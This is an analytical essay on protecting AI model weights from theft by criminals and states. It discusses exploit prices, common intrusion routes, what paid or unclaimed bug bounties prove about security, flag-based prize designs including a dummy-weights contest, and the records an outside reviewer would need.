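The entry point affects the price of the exploits more than anything else. An OC3 group could barely afford them if it started with an edge device, and it would have only $300,000 left to pay ten professionals for several months. It couldn't afford to start with Chrome or an iPhone. An OC4 operation could afford any of the three, and the expense would be negligible for an OC5 operation.

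These totals are probably too low for a buyer, because they leave out the broker's resale margin. A margin of 50 per cent would raise the cheapest set to $1.05 million, slightly more than OC3's whole budget. The totals also leave out exploits for identity systems, accelerators and the developer's own services, for which there are no prices. But an attacker may not need all three exploits. If the developer has made a mistake in its setup, a single bug could be enough.

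States reuse their exploits, so one theft costs them less than the price of a full set. If an agency used the $7.6 million set in 50 operations, the cost would be $152,000 per operation. It might not manage 50, since one careless operation could reveal the bugs and end the others.

Higher bounties could also make exploits more expensive. Suppose larger bounties forced brokers to double their price for a virtual machine escape to $1 million. The cheapest set would then cost $1.2 million, which is more than an OC3 group can spend but only 12 per cent of OC4's budget and 0.12 per cent of OC5's. Raising prices is therefore most useful against rich criminals. It does very little to stop a state, so a bounty has to get the bug fixed to be useful there.

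### Cheaper ways in

An attacker who can't find or afford an unknown bug can use a known one, steal a password, trick or recruit an employee, or get in through a supplier. Pesoli and colleagues cite two collections of real incidents, from 2025 reports by Verizon and the security firm Mandiant, which investigates break-ins.

| How attackers first got in | Verizon, 2025 report | Mandiant, 2025 report |
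|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |
| Recruited insiders | – | – |

Credentials and phishing account for 38 per cent of breaches in Verizon's data, nearly twice as many as exploits, and 30 per cent in Mandiant's, slightly fewer than exploits. The exploit figures include bugs that already had a patch, so unknown bugs account for a smaller share of breaches than exploits as a whole. Both reports predate the rapid growth in AI bug-finding in 2026, which may have changed these shares.

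These were mostly attacks on ordinary organisations, and the counts leave out undetected attacks. A state that wants model weights may rely more on zero-days than a typical intruder does. The shares are therefore stronger evidence that several routes work than evidence of how often a weight thief would use each one.

Stolen credentials can be very cheap. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past common forms of two-step login for $400 a month. The $100,000 that Crowdfense offers for one edge-device exploit would pay for almost 21 years of that service. Phishing won't always work, and a developer can make it much harder by giving its staff hardware security keys, which RAND recommends from level 2. An attacker also doesn't have to start with a senior employee's password. In the Target breach, intruders started with a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to reach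 the retailer's customer data.

Known bugs often work as well as zero-days when the target hasn't installed the fix. The intruders who broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a bug in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had patched the bug more than two years earlier. The intruders used it to record what the employee typed and get a password that opened sensitive LastPass material. A LastPass bounty would probably not have covered another company's software on a home computer, and the bug had already been found.

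Companies can also be vulnerable soon after a patch. Ivanti patched a serious bug in its gateway on 11 February 2025, and TrendAI says a hacking group began exploiting it in mid-March, after customers had had about a month to install the fix. Investigators also traced the group's tools to two compromised machines first seen in July 2024, six months before the disclosure of another Ivanti bug. TrendAI thinks the attackers either had a zero-day that nobody else knew about or were testing their equipment. Even a group that has a zero-day may not need it if customers are slow to update.

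Insiders can sometimes avoid the technical defences altogether. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a developer that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent

So there is nearly a two-thirds chance that someone leaks. With ten employees, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration, not a measured rate, and real employees may be much more reliable. But cutting the number of people with access helps, and it costs less than outbidding a broker. Nevo also thinks recruiters may pose as journalists or activists and persuade an employee that sharing the model serves a cause he already believes in.

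The known leaks of AI models fit this pattern better than they fit theft using zero-days. RAND counts one, arguably two, cases in which outsiders obtained one of the best models of its time, citing models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Nothing public suggests that either leak involved an exploit. Both companies had let outsiders use the model, so the leaks were failures to control copies rather than break-ins by a well-funded attacker.

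A simple calculation shows how much difference the other routes make. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of success with unknown bugs, 20 per cent with stolen credentials, 20 per cent with known bugs and 10 per cent with an insider. If he can try all four and the outcomes are independent, his overall chance is:

1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent

If bounties found every unknown bug in time, the first route would disappear and the thief's chance would fall to 42 per cent, which is still more than two-thirds of his original chance. Better protection against phishing, faster updates and fewer insiders would make the other three routes less likely to succeed, and fixing the bugs would then matter more.

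The calculation assumes that each route is enough on its own, and often it isn't. A stolen password may let the attacker use a model but not copy it. From level 3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff work with the weights only through simple software designed to prevent copying. Suppose the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of reaching this software and a 50 per cent chance of having a bug that defeats it. His chance of getting the weights is then 30 per cent. If the developer finds and fixes all such bugs, the attacker can no longer get the weights this way, however many passwords he steals.

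So a bug in the software around the weights could be worth far more to the developer than an equally severe bug in its website. Outsiders in a public bounty program are unlikely to find it, because they normally can't reach that software and Anthropic's rules would stop them from exploring if they did. The developer could instead invite a small group of researchers, give them the code and a test system with worthless weights, and pay them for any way they find to copy the weights file. This would resemble RAND's outside team, but with payment by results.

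Some defences also work against bugs that nobody has found. RAND quotes the exploit developer Mark Dowd as saying that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Such an attacker will eventually find a bug in whatever he can reach, so the AI developer should give him less to reach. At level 4, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days. A thief would face that delay whether he got in with a $7 million exploit chain or a stolen password, unless he could also get around the limiter.

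## What a paid or unclaimed reward proves about an AI developer's security

If an AI developer offers $100,000 for a way to reach its model weights and nobody claims the money within a year, the developer could present this as evidence that a break-in costs more than $100,000. Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed a version of this argument in 2002, but later work has shown that it assumes a great deal.

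### The cost to break a system

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If a search costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in five, the expected cost is $500,000, because failed searches count too. Schechter wanted a number that customers could use to compare products, because even experts had only crude rules of thumb.

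A company can use rewards to estimate upper and lower bounds on the cost to break its security. If it pays $50,000 for a working exploit, the cost is at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought it from the same person at the same price. If it offers $50,000 for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop, the cost is at least $50,000, because anyone who could find another for less would have collected the money.

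Schechter's precedent was RSA, an encryption company that offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. That was close to an ideal test, because people could work on their own computers without asking permission. He also thought a company could measure the security of a competitor's product by offering a reward for bugs in it. This method works for software that anyone can buy and take apart. A rival can't lawfully pay people to break into an AI developer's servers, so the developer has to run the test itself and set its rules.

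Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody reports a bug, to avoid overpaying. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers. In his example, the reward starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report. (The stated increase is a dollar a day, but the figures match a dollar an hour.) A researcher who has found a bug can wait for a higher price, but someone else may find and report it first. In his dissertation, Ozment found strong anecdotal evidence that such independent discoveries happen. But secret, high-quality exploits are rediscovered rarely enough that someone holding one could often wait for months without much risk.

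*Bug Auctions* also notes that the company won't hear about bugs that the finder would rather use himself or that are worth more to another buyer than the reward. Both exceptions are serious for an AI developer, because spy agencies use the bugs their own staff find and brokers may outbid the developer for other bugs.

*A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compares four types of market that could provide information about security: rewards from the software's maker, brokers, insurance against break-ins, and exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays out if someone demonstrates a particular attack by a certain date. If a contract that pays $100 trades at $12, traders think there is about a 12 per cent chance that someone will do so. Unlike a reward, the price is informative even when nobody has reported a bug. But these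 contracts need many traders, and *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 talk by Böhme, described the existing market as neither structured nor liquid. A contract on one AI developer would also give people a financial reason to break into that developer's systems.

### When an unclaimed reward gives a lower bound

An unclaimed reward is evidence of a high cost to break only if capable people have looked for a way in. To do that, they have to know about the reward and expect it to cover their time. According to Ozment, the effort of learning an unfamiliar product discourages people from starting, so he recommends a high initial reward to attract testers who will then stay. An AI developer's internal systems are probably harder to learn than a browser, so a reward that goes unclaimed for the first few months is weak evidence of security.

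Researchers must also be able to bear the risk of finding nothing. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of success, a $600,000 reward exceeds the expected cost of $500,000. But a researcher would lose $100,000 four times out of five, and few individuals can afford that. A reward could therefore go unclaimed even when it exceeds the cost to break.

The rules have to let researchers test the real target. Schechter's later work called for "full and complete" access to the product, but Anthropic's rules exclude most of the products a thief would pass through to reach the weights. The program therefore gives researchers no incentive to search for routes through those products.

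Researchers have to trust the company too. It could falsely claim that it already knew about a bug, or play down the bug's severity. Ozment proposes an independent third party that checks reports, ranks their severity and holds the reward money in escrow. OpenAI keeps sole discretion over ratings and rewards. It may use it fairly, but a researcher deciding whether to spend six months on a difficult target can't be sure of that.

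Finally, researchers must have no better offer, whether from a broker, an employer or another company's bounty.

Even if all these conditions hold, the lower bound is no higher than the reward. OpenAI's base maximum of $100,000 is 10 per cent of an OC3 group's budget and 1 per cent of an OC4 operation's. Anthropic's reported maximum of $10,000 equals an OC2 attacker's entire budget. Unclaimed rewards of these sizes therefore can't show that a developer would withstand an attack by a state.

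A state's costs may also be far lower than a bounty hunter's, because it can reuse its exploits. Schechter acknowledged a version of this problem in a footnote, writing that a system that costs $1,000 to break might adequately protect $100, but only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

A developer also needs to know who wants the weights. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, distinguished a product's security strength, which rewards can measure, from the risk of using it, which also depends on how many adversaries there are and what their incentives are. If a developer trains a much more valuable model and keeps it on the same servers, the risk increases even though the cost of breaking in stays the same.

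### How much a year of silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far to revise an estimate after a year without a claim. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an affordable route to a developer's weights exists, meaning one that a particular attacker could pay for. A year of the bounty program has some probability of exposing the route if it exists, and none if it doesn't.

Imagine 200 such developers, 100 of which have an affordable route. If their programs expose a route with a probability of 5 per cent, five of the 100 find out about theirs. That leaves 195 developers with silent programs, and 95 of them still have a route:

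95 ÷ 195 ≈ 0.49, or 49 per cent

The year of silence has lowered the estimate by one percentage point. If the programs expose a route with a probability of 60 per cent, 60 developers find out, and 40 of the remaining 140 still have a route. The estimate falls to 29 per cent. In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *d* is the probability that the program exposes a route:

estimate after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

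| Probability that a year exposes the route | Estimate after silence, starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

Someone who is fairly sure that a state could break in should still be fairly sure after a year in which nobody claims the reward, unless the bounty program is extremely good at exposing ways in.

A figure as low as 5 per cent is easy to arrive at. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a capable researcher spends serious time on the developer's systems. The chance that the rules let her test the right part is 30 per cent, the chance that she then finds the route is 50 per cent, and the chance that she reports it and the developer recognises what it is worth is 80 per cent:

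0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.048, or about 5 per cent

If a higher reward raised the first figure from 40 to 60 per cent, the total would rise to only 7 per cent. If the developer instead opened every relevant system to testing, the total would be 16 per cent. These inputs are invented, but with numbers like them, opening more systems to testing raises the total more than increasing the reward does.

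More years without a report lower the estimate that a route exists only if each year brings a new search. If an existing route had an independent 5 per cent chance of being reported each year, five years without a report would lower the estimate from 50 to 44 per cent. If nobody reported the route because the rules excluded the product it ran through, another five years without a report would not change the estimate.

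### What a paid top reward proves

A developer that pays its top reward learns that there was at least one serious way in. Schechter's upper bound on the cost of a break-in is less certain than it looks, because a researcher who sells to the developer for $100,000 might refuse to deal with a criminal at any price. Still, she presumably expected her search to cost less than the reward, and a thief with similar skills might have spent about as much on the same search. Once the developer fixes the bug, the payment is no longer an upper bound on the cost of the next break-in.

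In June 2024 Google launched kvmCTF, a program that rewards attacks on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. It offered $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine to the host computer (Google 2024). Shortly after the launch, Dark Reading reported that nobody had submitted anything.

On 7 July 2026, Openwall published an advisory about Januscape, a KVM bug that had been in Linux for 16 years, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who found it, says he used it in kvmCTF, Google's KVM bounty program, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. Google paid the full reward, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. The bug was already about 14 years old when kvmCTF opened, so the lack of reported exploits early in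 the program did not mean KVM was safe.

Kim has found other escapes besides Januscape. In June 2026 he published *ITScape*, which describes an escape from KVM on computers with Arm processors. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* credits him with another, on the kind of processor Januscape affects. One person therefore found at least three escapes in software that cloud companies had relied on for years. Others may remain, though some escapes are harder to use than others. The exploit code Kim released for Januscape only crashes the host, and he says he has kept back a version that takes it over, according to *16-Year-Old Linux KVM Flaw Lets Guest VMs Escape to Host*.

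Whether one payment suggests that many routes remain depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Suppose a system has either one affordable route or 20, and both are equally likely. If a year of the program finds each route with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of exactly one claim is 5 per cent with one route and 37.7 per cent with 20. After a single claim, the chance that there were 20 is:

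0.377 ÷ (0.377 + 0.05) ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent

If there were 20 routes and the developer has fixed only the one that was claimed, 19 are still open. But if the program finds each route with a probability of 60 per cent, 20 routes would lead to about 12 claims, so a single claim almost certainly means that there was only one route, which the developer has now fixed. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. Kim's three escapes suggest that they aren't, since someone who has learned how to find one KVM bug is well placed to find the next.

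A payment doesn't guarantee that the developer is the only buyer either. Ozment warns that a tester could report a bug, collect the reward and then sell the bug to someone else as a short-lived exploit, which could be enough for a weight thief. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if anyone uses the bug in an attack before the fix comes out. This deters resale only if the withheld part is worth more than the second sale.

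### Prizes that require proof of an attack

Some companies make researchers demonstrate an attack by capturing a flag, a secret value they can get only if the attack works. The company can then check the result quickly, with less room for argument over how serious the bug is.

Apple builds Target Flags into its operating systems so that researchers can prove how much control they gained. Each time a device starts, the system chooses random numbers and stores them in memory that every program can read. To prove that she can run her own code inside another program, a researcher makes that program jump to the address given by one of these numbers, which crashes it. The crash log records the address, which shows Apple how much control she had. Other flags prove lesser powers, such as reading or writing memory. The level of control affects the reward, and Apple requires flags for the maximum reward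 wherever they are available.

A researcher who captures a flag gets confirmation of her reward before Apple has fixed the bug. Apple's bounty guidelines also let her claim a reward for part of an exploit chain and submit the complete chain any time before Apple releases the fix. These rules make it less risky to attempt a chain, and they give Apple better evidence about its security. If nobody claims the top reward but several people capture the lesser flags, Apple knows that capable researchers are trying and how far they got.

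Apple raised its rewards for attacks on Gatekeeper and iCloud to encourage more research, rather than treating the lack of successful attacks as proof that they were safe. It also said that the spyware chains used against iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop, so an unclaimed $2 million reward may be less than attackers already spend.

In kvmCTF, a researcher reserves a time slot, logs in to a virtual machine and tries to capture a flag from the computer hosting it. Lesser attacks earn between $10,000 and $100,000. A full escape pays $250,000, more than twice the bounty that would match a sale to a broker in the earlier example. Kim's decision to submit his exploit fits that estimate, but one researcher's choice is weak evidence.

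Google had previously run a similar contest for attacks on the Linux kernel and containers. Contestants had to gain administrator privileges on a test cluster and read a flag. Vela (2022) reports that after Google raised the rewards to between $31,337 and $50,337, it received nine submissions in three months and paid more than $175,000. Google then raised the maximum to $91,337. Vela explained that Google had to match researchers' expectations to get their attention. This is consistent with what happened when Google later increased the rewards in its main bounty.

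Pwn2Own attracts skilled teams to scheduled contests. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3M Paid* (2026) reports that contestants won $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days in three days, or about $27,600 per zero-day. A team from STARLabs SG broke out of VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines on servers, and crossed the boundary between different customers' machines. Pwn2Own added a category for AI software at its Berlin event in 2025, which produced seven of the 28 zero-days that year. The category partly makes up for the lack of bounties for the tools that developers use to run models.

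Microsoft's Zero Day Quest is less useful as a test of any single target. For the first edition, which ended in 2025, Microsoft offered up to $4 million for bugs in its cloud and AI products and paid $1.6 million. The unspent $2.4 million isn't evidence of good security, because the amount paid depended on how many reports Microsoft received and how serious the bugs were.

| Prize | What the researcher has to do | Top reward | Result |
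|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, zero-click chain | Take over a current iPhone and capture flags | $2 million before bonuses | Several awards of $500,000 in the whole bounty by October 2025 |
| Apple, broad iCloud access | Get unauthorised access to iCloud accounts | $1 million | No success by October 2025 |
| Apple, Gatekeeper | Bypass it completely without user action | $100,000 | No success by October 2025 |
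| Google, kvmCTF | Escape a virtual machine and capture a flag | $250,000 | Full reward reported in 2026 |
| Google, kernel and container contest | Take over a test cluster and read a flag | $91,337 (2022) | Nine submissions in three months, before the last increase |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Exploit an updated product at a scheduled event | – | 47 zero-days, $1.3 million |
| Zero Day Quest, first edition | Report bugs in Microsoft's cloud and AI products | $4 million for all reports | $1.6 million |

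### A prize for stealing a dummy weight file

An AI developer could apply these designs to the test system described earlier. It would copy the systems around its real weights, put a file of worthless weights in the copy, and pay anyone who got that file out.

The file should be as large as the real weights and consist of random numbers, because a contestant could compress a file of zeros to almost nothing, which would make the test too easy. The developer could divide the file into blocks and put a different secret value in each, so the values a contestant returned would prove which parts she had copied. Under the earlier example's limit on outgoing data, copying the whole file would take 23 days, but copying 1 per cent would take less than six hours. Paying a smaller reward for 1 per cent would show that someone could reach the file, and paying the full reward would show that she could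 also get around the limit or go unnoticed for long enough to copy everything.

The starting point determines which defences the prize tests.

| Where the contestant starts | What she has to defeat |
|---|---|
| The internet, with no access | Every layer, from the remote-access gateway to the weights |
| An ordinary employee's laptop | Identity systems, internal servers and the defences around the weights |
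| One virtual machine in the cluster | The virtual machine or container software, then the defences around the weights |
| An account allowed to use the model but not copy it | The software that prevents copying, and the limit on outgoing data |

A developer probably learns more for its money when researchers start inside its network. A researcher who starts from the internet may spend months on a gateway and never reach the software around the weights. Starting her with an employee's laptop in effect assumes that phishing has already worked, which is reasonable for a strong attacker.

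The size of the prize should also depend on the starting point. To test whether an OC3 group with $1 million could succeed starting from the internet, the developer would need to offer at least $1 million. If such a group could get into the network with a $100,000 exploit for an edge device, it would have $900,000 left, so a prize for the remaining steps should be at least that large.

Flags could also help with a problem that Guo and colleagues describe in selling exploits. If the seller reveals the details before the sale, the buyer can take them without paying, and if she doesn't, the buyer can't tell what the exploit is worth. They argue that a defender can set a price knowing only what an exploit achieves, which a captured dummy file shows. The contestant could prove that the attack works before she hands over a written explanation, though the developer might learn the method anyway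 by recording her traffic.

The developer could measure how good the contestants are by secretly planting weaknesses in the copy. If it planted ten and contestants found six, it could estimate that they find 60 per cent of similar weaknesses. With only ten planted, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. In the earlier calculation, that range means that a year in which nobody found any other route would lower a 50 per cent estimate to between 11 and 42 per cent. The true figure is likely to be closer to 42 per cent, because planted weaknesses are probably easier to find than the ones a state would use.

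### Fidelity, hoarding, the law and cost

The most serious objection is that the copy may differ from the real system. Google (2021) acknowledged that the easiest ways to exploit a bug weren't available in its kernel contest, because the lab used a hardened operating system. The contest is a fair test of other hardened machines but provides only weak evidence about ordinary ones. Google's kvmCTF prize also excludes bugs in QEMU, a program that often works with KVM to simulate the rest of a computer. At a cloud company that uses both, an attacker could escape a virtual machine through QEMU.

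A copy of an AI developer's network would probably leave out old servers, temporary exceptions and people who approve requests without reading them. Ozment similarly notes that software often attracts a flurry of bug reports after release because customers use it in ways that testers didn't anticipate. The developer could build the copy automatically from the real system's configuration files and have an outsider look for differences. But an accurate copy would also help a thief plan an attack on the real system. The developer could admit only researchers it has vetted, but then fewer people would search for bugs.

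Hoarding is harder to prevent. A state has no reason to reveal a good exploit for a prize, and an independent researcher may keep one while she waits for a higher reward or the next scheduled contest. A permanently open prize reduces the delay. Ozment preferred a continuous auction because a tester who has to wait for the next round may sell the bug on the black market. The developer should also pay for every distinct route. According to Dark Reading, only the first successful submission to kvmCTF earns the reward. If this means the first for any bug, someone with a different escape has no reason to report it there once someone else has claimed the prize.

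A prize could also tempt an engineer who built the copy to tell a friend how to break in. Ozment suggests sting operations, in which security staff pose as testers and try to recruit engineers for such a scheme. That might deter some people, but a developer would need to avoid making its staff distrust the security team.

A developer can remove much of the legal risk for contestants by giving them permission to attack its own machines. It may not be able to give permission for other companies' products on those machines, because their licences may restrict testing. Some contestants' governments may also require them to report what they find. The rules should say who will report each bug to the product's maker. If contestants may report bugs themselves and keep the maker's bounty as well, the developer's prize has to cover only part of the price they could get elsewhere. For a KVM escape,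 for example, Google's $250,000 reward would cover much of that price.

The cost is probably manageable for a large developer. With a rising reward that returns to its starting value after each claim, Ozment estimates the budget as:

budget = daily increase × number of days + number of claims × starting reward

If the reward starts at $250,000 and rises by $1,000 a day for two years, three claims would cost at most:

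$1,000 × 730 + 3 × $250,000 = $1.48 million

That is about 2 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, although it excludes the equipment and staff needed to run the copy. A prize that matched an OC4 operation's budget would cost far more. Three claims at $10 million each would cost $30 million, and the developer would still have learned little about an attacker that already has the exploits.

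### Records an outside reviewer would need

Nobody outside the company can calculate any of these probabilities from an advertised maximum, so a reviewer would need access to the program's records. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their strictest proposal for AI developers would verify security with audits, in-person inspections, incident reports and break-in tests by independent government teams. A reviewer with those powers could also examine bounty records with little extra effort.

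The reviewer should start with a list of every payment, including the product and severity rating for each. The median and largest awards would show whether the program attracts the kind of work a strong attacker would need. If a program has paid 400 rewards and none above $5,000, an unclaimed $100,000 reward may mean only that nobody with the necessary skills took part. The dates of the reports and fixes would show how long each bug remained usable.

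Next, the reviewer would need to know how many hours skilled people spent searching each system. Most bounties don't record these hours, but a prize with reserved time slots records some of them automatically. Ozment proposed giving testers a discount on submission fees if they registered in advance, so that the company would know roughly how many there were. Today the reviewer would also need to know how contestants used AI tools, because ten hours with a capable model may cover more code than a hundred hours without one. The developer's own AI searches should be counted separately.

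The reviewer should read every claim for the top reward in full, including those that the developer rejected, downgraded or closed as duplicates, and check the reasons for each decision. Wang and colleagues note that Google's reviewers adjust rewards for an attack's limitations and the quality of the report. An AI developer needs similar discretion. But if it turned down a working attack because the bug was in another company's gateway, the top reward would remain unclaimed even though someone had found a way in.

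The reviewer should compare the bounty reports with the results of internal tests and with real incidents, including intrusions that the developer stopped before the intruder reached the weights. If a hired team found ten serious weaknesses in systems that the bounty covered, and hunters had reported only one of them, the bounty would probably also miss many of the bugs an intruder would use. If an intruder got in through a bug that had been in scope all year, the reviewer should find out whether anyone had tested that system and whether the developer had rejected a report of the bug.
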